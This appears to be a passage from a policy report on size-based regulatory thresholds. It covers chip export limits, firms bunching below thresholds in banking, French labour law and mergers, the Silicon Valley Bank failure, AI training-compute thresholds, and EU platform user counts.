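The H800 was more than three times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia could not sell in China without a licence. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s.

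The government closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link condition, so a processing performance of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre, to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several small ones. Within a week it told Nvidia that the rule applied to its chips immediately.

The chips already in China stayed in use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote low-level code to make up for the H800's slower links. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

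Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. For chips of its density, the government's lower tier began at a performance score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. It was much slower than the H100 at raw calculation, but its memory was about a fifth faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, so the H20 was strong at a kind of computation that the AI laws don't count.

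In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not require a licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In August the government agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000. That range includes Nvidia's H200, whose performance of about 15,800 is more than three times the limit set in 2022.

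## Statistical studies of firms that gather just below size thresholds

Nvidia published its chips' specifications, so anyone could see that the A800 had been trimmed to fit the American limit. A firm's motive is harder to infer from its size. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets may be avoiding the rules that start at $10 billion, or it may just happen to be that big. Economists therefore look at many firms together. Without the rules, there should be roughly as many banks with $9.9 billion as with $10.1 billion. If there are far more banks just below the threshold than just above it, a pattern called bunching, some of those below it probably chose to be there. The size of the excess also gives a rough idea of what the rules cost.

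### Why a firm would stop short

A threshold creates a notch when crossing it adds a lump-sum cost. Suppose crossing $10 billion in assets subjects a bank to extra rules that cost it $700,000 a year. A bank that would otherwise hold $10.01 billion should shed $10 million, because it loses almost no profit by doing so. A bank that would otherwise hold $30 billion should ignore the threshold, and a bank of some size in between would do equally well either way.

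Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, work out where that bank is. They assume that a bank has to offer higher interest rates to attract more deposits, so its profit is nearly flat around its best size and falls faster the further it moves away. If the best size is S and the threshold is T, staying at the threshold costs the bank this share of its profit:

1 − (1 + ln(S ÷ T)) × (T ÷ S)

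where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to a $10 billion threshold, using their figures for American banks. Profit is about 1.6% of assets, and the rules cost 0.41% of profit.

| Bank's best size | Yearly profit at that size | Profit lost by staying at $10 billion | Cost of the rules | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.2 billion | $163 million | $32,000 | $669,000 | Stay below |
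| $10.5 billion | $168 million | $194,000 | $689,000 | Stay below |
| $11 billion | $176 million | $750,000 | $722,000 | Cross |
| $12 billion | $192 million | $2.8 million | $787,000 | Cross |

A bank whose best size is about $10.98 billion is indifferent between operating at that size and staying at the $10 billion threshold. Every bank with a best size between those two figures should gather at the threshold, leaving a gap just above it. Firms far above the threshold pay the cost and keep their size, so a notch mostly affects firms that would otherwise have been slightly over the threshold.

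### From the pile to the cost

Researchers estimate the cost of crossing a threshold from the pile just below it and the gap just above it. The standard method comes from Kleven and Waseem (2012), *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, the draft of an article on Pakistani income tax that appeared in 2013. They count the taxpayers in narrow income bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many people the bands near the threshold would have held if there were no threshold.

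In an invented example, the curve predicts 40 banks per $1 billion of size around the $10 billion threshold. There are 14 more banks than predicted just below the threshold and 14 fewer between $10 billion and $10.875 billion (21 instead of 35). At the predicted rate, 14 banks span $0.35 billion, so the indifferent bank seems to have a best size of $10.35 billion. By the formula above, the rules then cost about 0.06% of profit.

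The gap should be empty, but 60% of the expected banks are still in it. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, meaning that some people don't notice the threshold or can't adjust cheaply. If only 40% of the banks could respond, the response of those banks was $0.35 billion ÷ 0.4, or $0.875 billion. The indifferent bank is then at $10.875 billion, and the rules cost about 0.33% of profit, nearly six times the first estimate. Both calculations use the same counts, but the lost profit grows roughly with the square of the distance from the threshold, so an error in estimating frictions produces a much larger error in the estimated cost.

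Large frictions kept many taxpayers in Pakistan from responding to tax thresholds. Between 2006 and 2008, someone who moved into a higher tax bracket paid the higher rate on their whole income, so a small raise could leave them with less money. Kleven and Waseem found clear bunching below these thresholds, known as notches, but about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of self-employed people in the range where earning more had made them worse off did not adjust their income. When a 2008 reform removed a notch for wage earners, the bunching there disappeared, which is good evidence that the notch had caused it.

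Weak bunching just below a threshold is poor evidence that a rule costs firms little, because firms may overlook the threshold or be unable to control their size precisely. Banks have lawyers who monitor thresholds, so they probably overlook fewer of them than salaried workers do, but no bank fully controls its deposits or the prices of its assets.

### Banks that hold back their growth

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set two asset thresholds for American banks. At $10 billion, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, set up a risk committee, answer to a new consumer protection agency, and accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to write a plan for winding itself down in an orderly way if it failed.

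Alvero and colleagues studied about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with more than $1 billion in assets, from 2001 to 2019. After the act, banks clustered just below $10 billion and $50 billion. They had not done so before the act, and they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. The researchers assumed that bank sizes would otherwise follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in size, rather than fitting a curve to the bands on either side. They then looked for the regulatory cost that best reproduced the distortion.

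The rules at $10 billion cost banks an estimated 0.41% of yearly profit, and those at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is $4.16 million a year, enough to pay about 52 compliance officers. Estimates from the banks' own surveys are usually much larger. A bank that wants lighter rules has reason to exaggerate their cost in a survey, but to exaggerate it by shrinking below a threshold, the bank would have to give up business.

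The estimate may still be too low. The model allows for random movements in a bank's measured size, but not for banks that do not react at all. By Kleven and Waseem's reasoning, such banks lead to an underestimate of the rules' cost. The estimate also subtracts anything the bank gains from complying, such as cheaper funding because lenders trust it more.

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) followed banks near the thresholds over time and found that those just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on loans. These banks seem to have actually held back their growth, partly at borrowers' expense. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), also mentions anecdotes of larger banks staying just below the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds.

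Many banks only delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold. Allison Nicoletti, an accounting researcher, and two colleagues found that banks slowed their growth as they approached it and sped up afterwards. In an interview quoted by Treasury News Network, she explained that buying another bank spreads the fixed costs of the new rules over more assets. A rule meant to keep banks modest in size can therefore encourage mergers. A bank that grows from $9.5 billion to $13 billion in one purchase leaves a gap above the threshold, but it hasn't stayed small.

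If a threshold causes firms to bunch just below it, the bunching should move when the threshold does. Starting in 2020, American regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold for banks with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed paper *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares data from before and after the change, covering 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion eased, and banks crossed that size about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, where the added duties were lighter.

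There is less evidence at the new thresholds than there appears to be in the charts, because each bank is counted once every quarter. A bank that stayed at $95 billion from 2020 to 2023 would account for 16 observations. Only five banks grew past $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before. The Cleveland Fed didn't attempt an estimate for the $700 billion threshold because only six banks came near it.

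### Banks that shrink for the end of the year

The largest international banks can stay below a threshold more cheaply by shrinking briefly when the regulator is measuring. Global regulators give each of them a yearly score that roughly measures its share of world banking activity. The score has 13 components (12 before 2021), and ten of them, with 87% of the weight, use figures from the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank whose score reaches 130 basis points (1.3%) joins the list of global systemically important banks and has to fund itself with extra capital, which starts at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rises in steps every 100 basis points.

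Suppose a bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 140 for most of the year. If it cuts its score to 125 in the last week of December, it avoids having to hold €5 billion of capital, and it can rebuild the business in January.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly systemic importance scores for 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020. At year-end, scores fell by about 5 points for ordinary banks and nearly 20 for those on the list of systemically important banks, with drops of more than 70 points for some. An earlier study of euro-area banks by Behn and others found an extra drop of around 12 points for listed banks. Garcia and colleagues calculate that without the year-end drop, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment in at least one year, with three joining the list and ten moving up a step.

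The year-end drop alone doesn't prove that banks were avoiding the surcharge, because business slows in late December anyway and some taxes and levies also depend on year-end figures. Garcia and colleagues found that listed banks with less capital to spare shrank more than other listed banks, which fits avoidance but could have other explanations.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) had a better design. It followed 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022, starting before the surcharges came into force in 2016. It compared banks whose scores were close to a step, where a small cut in score could save a lot of capital, with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the surcharges. Afterwards, the banks close to a step cut their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) much more at year-end. The rules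 accounted for about half of the total year-end drop, or some €30 trillion in the face value of contracts, about 5% of the world total. The evidence of a similar drop in short-term lending between banks was weaker.

The threshold accounts for half of the December drop, a large effect given that derivatives make up less than 7% of the score. Attributing the whole drop to the threshold would overstate avoidance by a factor of two.

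Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, suggest measuring banks by their average over the year. In one market for short-term loans, banks start cutting back six or seven days before year-end and take more than ten days to return to normal. Averaging the four quarter-end figures would still give December 31 a quarter of the weight, so Torstensson and Welz think daily averages would work best.

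When some banks avoid the threshold, others also have more reason to do so, because each bank's score depends on its share of the total. If other banks shrink in December, a bank that does nothing gets a higher score. An AI threshold that depended on the largest current models would share some of this weakness, since each developer's position would depend on what its rivals reported.

### French firms that report fewer employees

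For many years, French firms took on more duties when they reached 50 employees, including a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee, and a profit-sharing scheme. In the tax records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used those records for 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the duties cost. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. In France the line bulges just below 50 employees, dips just above, then continues at a lower level. The bulge and dip show that some firms stay below the threshold. The lower level suggests that larger firms also employ fewer people than they otherwise would, as if the duties raised the cost of every worker.

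"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that the labour laws that apply to French firms from 50 employees cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and reduce welfare by 3.4% of GDP. Much of the loss arises because French wages can't fall far, so the extra cost leads to unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. By these estimates, workers lose most and small firms gain, because small firms pay slightly lower wages without having the duties.

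These findings assume that the firms in the tax records have the number of employees they declare. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, which list every employee and carry heavy fines for errors. They used the same definition as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

About half of firms with just under 50 employees on the payroll declared fewer employees than they had, compared with about 70% of firms just above 50. The share that left out exactly one employee jumped at 50 employees on the payroll, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on. In each case, the omission brings the declared headcount to 49.

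Deliberate under-reporting explains the staircase better than errors in the payroll data do. If many firms really had 49 employees and the payroll count was sometimes one too high, those firms would appear to have 50 and to be hiding one. But the count would sometimes be too low as well, producing a matching staircase of firms that seemed to exaggerate their size. Askenazy and colleagues found no such staircase.

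Underreporting headcount also seems to help firms avoid works councils. The proportion of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passes 49. The legal headcount is complicated to calculate and employees and unions can't check it, so they often rely on the figure in the firm's published accounts, which comes from the tax form. A false number on that form brings no tax penalty.

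*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), a longer paper, also compares firms on each side of the threshold and follows firms over time. It finds little sign that the threshold held back growth or performance. The duties, which include a works council, can cost a typical firm tens of thousands of euros a year, but the estimate of 3.4% of GDP now looks much too high. Much of the apparent stunted growth was inaccurate reporting, and many of the missed cases were firms with 50 or more employees that declared 49.

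### Small listed companies and drug deals

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, required an outside auditor to check the financial controls of American listed companies. Regulators kept postponing the rule for companies with less than $75 million of public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. GAO, the federal audit office, found in a sample of 96 companies that compliance costs were 19% higher for those without an exemption. The sample is too small and selective to represent all listed companies.

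*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies deliberately stayed below the threshold between 2003 and 2008. They invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which are real changes to the business. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and published more bad news, which lowers the measured float without making the company smaller. A cluster of firms just below a threshold can therefore include both kinds of response, and counting the firms does not distinguish them.

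Merging companies can also adjust to stay below a threshold, because they negotiate the price that determines whether they must notify the government. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, used data on more than 16,000 drug projects to study what happened when one drug company bought another. Projects were less likely to continue if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. The paper estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were meant to shut down a future competitor.

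Deals with an overlap gathered just below the notification threshold. Deals without one didn't, although their buyers would have saved the same paperwork. This is more worrying than the bunching by banks just below $10 billion, because most of those are ordinary banks trying to save money, while here the deals that most needed scrutiny were the ones that avoided it. Bunching most reduces a threshold's sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases it catches, when those cases have the most to gain from staying below it.

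### Looking for the same pattern among AI developers

AI developers face notches at 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and some of the reasoning carries over. A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could stop at 10^26 and save a sixth of its compute. If prediction error falls with the 0.15th power of compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos assume, the error would rise by

1.2^0.15 − 1 ≈ 2.8%

which is barely more than the 2% they consider detectable. Stopping short would cost the developer little in quality. But the California and New York duties are also cheap for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run, so the incentive to stop short may be weak as well.

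Economists can use the clustering of banks just below a size threshold to estimate the cost of a rule in dollars, because they know roughly how profit changes with a bank's size. Nobody outside an AI company knows how a 2.8% increase in error affects its revenue, so outsiders could learn little about the cost of the rules even from a clear cluster of models just below 10^26 operations.

There are also too few models to detect bunching reliably. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 operations and 24 above 10^26, leaving 53 between the two. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would have taken between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 30 tries, so the number just below the threshold would have to be about twice what was expected to give fair confidence of bunching. The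 test is weaker still because the true count is probably lower than the forecast and several of the models would come from the same company. The Cleveland Fed gave up on its $700 billion threshold with a similar number of banks.

AI developers also move past a threshold much faster than banks do. The banks in Alvero and colleagues' study grew by an average of 7.7% a year, so a typical one needs about 17 months to go from $9 billion to $10 billion. The compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate the same proportional increase takes 24 days. Compute also grows in jumps, because a company chooses the size of a run when it reserves the chips, and its next model may be several times larger. It is therefore doubtful that a smooth curve shows what the company would have done without the law.

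The three kinds of response seem unequally likely:

- **Real shrinkage** would mean a smaller training run, which would be hard to tell from ordinary thrift.
- **Changed timing** can't reduce training compute, because the total is cumulative and never goes back down. It could affect the state laws' $500 million revenue test, if a company near that figure pushed a large contract into January.
- **Changed reporting** is the easiest. Developers calculate their own totals, and they have some room in deciding which operations count, for instance with low-precision arithmetic. Like a French headcount, the figure is complicated to work out and outsiders can't check it.

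French payroll records revealed the under-reporting because they measured firm size independently. The closest equivalent for AI would be the records of the cloud companies and data centres where the training took place, which show how many chips ran and for how long. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are too imprecise to reveal under-reporting.

A proper study would need the compute used in every sizeable training run, including those below the threshold, from before and after each law took effect. The state laws and the EU's notification rule mainly produce information about models above the threshold, where firms staying below it would leave a gap, and no regulator publishes a list of the models below. The EU comes closest to having the data, because its AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to record their training compute and give the figure to the Commission if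 asked. With so few developers, the Commission might learn more by also asking how large each company planned a run to be when it reserved the chips, and comparing that with the run's final size.

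## Case evidence from asset-size tiers: bank failures and unreported mergers

Bunching shows that firms respond to size thresholds, but not whether the firms that later cause harm are above or below them. Individual failures are better evidence on that question. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the sixteenth-largest US bank, collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. By then, strict supervision was automatic only for banks with at least $250 billion.

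### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion threshold applied to bank holding companies, the parent companies that own most large American banks. Medium-sized banks soon complained that it treated them like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2015 SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no risk to the financial system. SVB then had about $40 billion in assets. It reached $51 billion at the end of 2017, and the following May Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. The American economy had grown by about 37% in dollar terms since 2010, so a threshold that kept pace would have been about $69 billion.

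The Federal Reserve sparingly used its power to keep the stricter standards for banks just below the new threshold. Its 2019 rules sorted large banks into four categories.

| Category | Banks covered | Fed stress test | Liquidity coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Globally important banks | Yearly | Full |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Yearly | Full |
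| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities | Yearly | Full or 85% |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion or more | Every two years | None, or 70% for heavy users of short-term wholesale funding |

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The liquidity coverage ratio is the bank's cash and easily sold assets divided by the withdrawals it should expect over 30 days of financial stress. A bank subject to the full rule must keep this ratio at 100% or more.

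### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's customers were mostly venture-backed technology companies, which received a great deal of money during the pandemic. SVB's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its largest group of bonds had an average duration of six years, so the group would lose roughly 6% of its value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates. By the end of 2022, that group was worth about $15 billion less than the $91 billion at which SVB carried it in its accounts, a loss nearly equal to the parent company's entire equity of about $16 billion.

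Depositors had good reason to run, because 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) deposits were uninsured, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank.

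SVB grew so quickly that the Fed's rules for larger banks applied to it late. The Fed measured a bank's size by its average assets over four quarters, and when SVB's average passed $100 billion in 2021, its actual assets were already above $140 billion. Some of the new duties began only after a transition period. The table compares SVB's position with what the Fed later said the earlier rules would have required.

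| Duty | Under the earlier rules | SVB in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | Exempt |
| Rule on stable long-term funding | Full | Exempt |
| Fed stress test | Earlier start | First test due in 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the company | Required | Exempt |
| Subtracting paper losses on bonds held for possible sale from capital | Required | Exempt |
| Plan for winding down the parent company | Required | Exempt |

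The Fed's staff estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The requirement would have revealed a real weakness but didn't apply to SVB, so SVB was a missed case for this requirement.

The capital rule would have shown less. Subtracting the paper losses it counted would have removed about $1.9 billion from SVB's capital and cut its main capital ratio from about 12% to 10.4%, still above the required 7%. Neither set of rules counted the $15 billion loss on bonds that SVB had said it would hold until they matured.

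### The dispute over the cause

The Federal Reserve's own review (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed SVB's managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found. Its fourth finding was that the looser rules, together with pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had impeded supervision. regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes a more cautious passage, saying that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

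American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* blames SVB's failure on inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. That explains why SVB's bonds lost value, but every American bank faced the same rates and few failed. A better argument against blaming the law is that SVB might well have passed the stress test it was spared when the threshold rose. In the Fed's severe scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and the ten-year rate fell to 0.75%. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that scenario, so even an early, yearly test would have missed the danger.

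The case for the liquidity rule is stronger. The rule would have made SVB hold more cash, and so fewer long-term bonds, throughout 2021 and 2022, which might have prevented the loss that started the run. But meeting the requirement would not have covered the run itself. The rule assumes that at most 40% of an ordinary company's uninsured deposits leave within 30 days, while SVB's customers tried to withdraw about 85% of all its deposits in two days. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank in the top global tier, reported a liquidity ratio of 144% for the end of 2022 and still needed a rescue the month SVB failed.

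Supervisors could have acted under either set of rules. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), the review's initial findings, released in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, Starling's second report, published on 30 November, found that supervisors had in fact taken substantial action but had not resolved the weaknesses. The report attributed this to divided authority between Washington and the regional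 Reserve Banks.

Bowman says the first Starling report found that the 2018 law did not cause the delays. That may be right, but the dispute is broader, because a law can exempt a bank from a liquidity rule without slowing its examiners. The Fed also did not release the first report in full. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history, as Once also notes.

Both reviews came from people with a stake in the answer. Barr helped write the Dodd-Frank Act as a Treasury official, while Bowman voted for the 2019 rules as a Fed governor and now wants to raise thresholds again. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, called Barr's conclusions about supervisory culture the most interesting in the review but the most vague. The liquidity estimates are firmer because they apply a written formula to SVB's balance sheet.

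The threshold was therefore probably a secondary cause of SVB's failure. It exempted the bank from the liquidity rule, which made the failure more likely, but supervisors already knew about the weaknesses and could have demanded changes at a bank of any size.

Crossing a threshold may also have slowed supervisors. When SVB outgrew the Fed's regional-bank group in 2021, a new supervisory team took over, and it did not issue its first full rating until August 2022.

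### Trouble from below the top tier

Regulators also closed Signature Bank, with $110 billion in assets, on 12 March, and First Republic, which had $213 billion at the end of 2022, on 1 May. Like SVB, both had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range in which Congress had made strict supervision optional. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion for SVB, $13 billion for First Republic and $2.5 billion for Signature.

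Restoring the $50 billion threshold would not have brought Signature or First Republic under most of the Dodd-Frank standards. Those standards depend on a firm's legal form as well as its size, and neither bank had a holding company.

Exempting mid-sized banks makes sense if one of them can fail without hurting the rest. But on 12 March the government judged that SVB and Signature threatened the whole banking system, and it protected all their depositors, including the uninsured. *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) reports that Barr's review faulted the Fed for not anticipating this threat.

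A threshold applies to each bank separately, but the harm from a failure also depends on how many other banks are exposed in the same way. About 90% of Signature's deposits and 68% of First Republic's were uninsured, so news of a run at one bank gave customers of the others a reason to leave. In the condition p > C/(rM), M, the size of the harm, should therefore include the damage to similar banks. Including it makes some duties worthwhile for a $200 billion bank that would not be worthwhile if its failure harmed no other bank.

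### Scoring banks on more than size

Regulators already use a richer measure at the top, the yearly score that some banks shrink in December to reduce. The Basel Committee, which coordinates bank rules internationally, builds it from five categories worth 20% each:

- size
- links with other financial firms
- services that would be hard to replace, such as processing payments
- complexity, such as the volume of derivatives
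- business across borders

Each category has between one and four indicators. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the sample's payments scores 200 on that indicator. The overall score is a weighted average of the indicator scores. American regulators also calculate a second score, which uses reliance on short-term wholesale funding instead of the hard-to-replace category, and apply whichever capital surcharge is higher.

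A score that covers several categories catches a bank that is modest in size but central to payments or derivatives, which a test of assets alone would miss. It would not have caught SVB. The sampled banks have total exposures of roughly $100 trillion, so SVB's share was about 0.2%, or 21 points for size. Even with the same share in every other category, its overall score would have been 21, far below the 130 that brings a surcharge. Its actual score was surely lower because it had little cross-border or derivatives business.

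The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world, but it is a poor guide to how likely the bank is to fail. SVB's danger signs were rapid growth, uninsured deposits and long-term bonds, none of which is an indicator in the score. Adding more measures helps only if one of them tracks the danger. Uninsured deposits look like the obvious choice now partly because of hindsight, since plenty of banks with large corporate customers survived 2023.

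### Higher thresholds since 2025

Since 2025, regulators have been raising most thresholds. In November 2025 the FDIC raised several, including the size at which a bank must have its accounts audited, and tied them to inflation. In December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its strictest risk-management guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. In September 2026 the agencies doubled the size below which a healthy bank can go 18 months between examinations, from $3 billion to $6 billion, as a new housing law required.

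证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report, says that the Fed is considering a larger change. It would raise the top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion and, for some duties, the lower one from $100 billion to about $150 billion, to reflect economic growth since 2019. Only Congress can change the stress tests for banks above $100 billion or the stricter standards above $250 billion, but the Fed can remove capital-planning, liquidity and reporting duties that it added itself.

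In October Bowman announced that the Fed would consider new thresholds later in the year (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). They would then rise every five years with inflation and economic growth. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman argues that fixed dollar thresholds make compliance more burdensome even for banks whose relative size and risk have stayed the same, and that some thresholds have not changed in four decades. The proposal was still in development when she testified on 1 December.

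SVB is a rough test of the plan. It tripled in size in two years, and by its four-quarter average it would have crossed a $150 billion threshold only about six months after it crossed $100 billion. Signature, at $110 billion, would have been below the threshold even if it had had a holding company. The plan's bigger weakness is that it adjusts for economic growth but doesn't address the risks that sank SVB, which had little to do with its size.

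Higher thresholds may also encourage mergers. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in the past decade, according to 证券时报. Lawyers expect more once crossing $100 billion in assets costs less.

### Mergers too small to report

Merger law offers a cleaner test of a threshold's effect, because Congress changed one abruptly. Starting in February 2001, merging firms had to notify the government in advance only of deals above $50 million, up from $15 million.

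Notified deals fell 76%, from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002. That figure overstates the threshold's effect, because the technology boom ended at about the same time and companies made fewer deals of every size.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the 2001 exemption. He compared deals small enough to become exempt with larger deals that still had to be reported, before and after the change. If, for example, small deals between competitors rose from 100 to 120 a year while large ones fell from 100 to 90, the estimated effect would be 20 − (−10) = 30 deals a year, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply.

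As with the drug deals, saving on paperwork is a poor explanation for the rise. Wollmann concludes that effectively all of it came from firms responding to weaker scrutiny. The threshold legally determines only who must file, but in practice it has also determined which deals anyone examines.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that Wollmann's study does not show that the extra mergers harmed anyone. The objection is fair, since two small competitors may merge only to cut costs, and the study's data did not include prices or quality.

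*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) examined more than 4,000 purchases of dialysis clinics that companies attempted over two decades. Patients with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week, so they choose among clinics near home, and a purchase worth a few million dollars can put all of a town's clinics under one owner. Medicare, the public insurer, sets the price for most patients, so clinics compete on quality. Antitrust agencies regularly intervened in harmful deals that they heard about, but almost never in deals exempt from reporting. After the exempt deals, local ownership became more concentrated, and patients were hospitalized and died at higher rates.

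This is much stronger evidence of missed cases than the bank failures, because it covers thousands of deals and compares those above the threshold with those below it. But lost competition may not have caused all of the harm. ScienceBlog's *Acquisitions by for-profit dialysis companies hurt patient health, survival and transplant rates* describes a Duke University study of more than 1,200 purchases by large chains between 1998 and 2010. The chains replaced skilled nurses with cheaper technicians, gave each employee more patients and changed the drugs they prescribed.

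The Duke researchers also found that patients did worse, but concluded that the cause was the practices the new owners brought with them, not greater market power. If so, a lower notification threshold would stop only part of the harm, because merger law lets the agencies block a purchase for reducing competition, but not for bringing in a worse owner.

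## Case evidence from audience-size tiers: large platforms and small harmful services

The price of a dialysis clinic is a poor guide to whether its sale will hurt patients. Lawmakers had a better reason for sorting online platforms by audience, because a harmful post can hurt more people if more people see it. The expected harm from a service is roughly

harm ≈ number of users × chance that a user comes to harm × severity of the harm

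The number of users is a good proxy for total harm if the rate and severity of harm vary little between services. Suppose a social network has 50 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 500 people. A network with 5 million users and the same rate harms 50. But a forum with only 20,000 users harms 400 people if it harms one in 50. An audience threshold low enough to catch that forum would also catch a vast number of harmless sites.

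### How the EU counts users

The EU's Digital Services Act has rules for online platforms of any size (EU Law Analysis, 2026), but applies its stricter rules only to those with at least 45 million monthly users. The legislators reasoned that very large services cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, and the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) repeats this reasoning.

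The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population moves 5% from its 2020 level. By late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, or about 0.6%. Reaching a tenth of Europeans means much the same now as it did in 2020, so the threshold drifts very little, unlike 10^26 FLOP.

Platforms count their own users and publish the figure every six months. An "active recipient" is anyone who sees content on the service, even without registering, clicking or buying. Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, notes that the EU's General Court accepts a minimum visit of 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Platforms should leave out bots where they can and avoid counting anyone twice, but they may not track people to do so.

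The choice of method can matter a great deal. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, just above the threshold, and 132.5 million logged-out visits.

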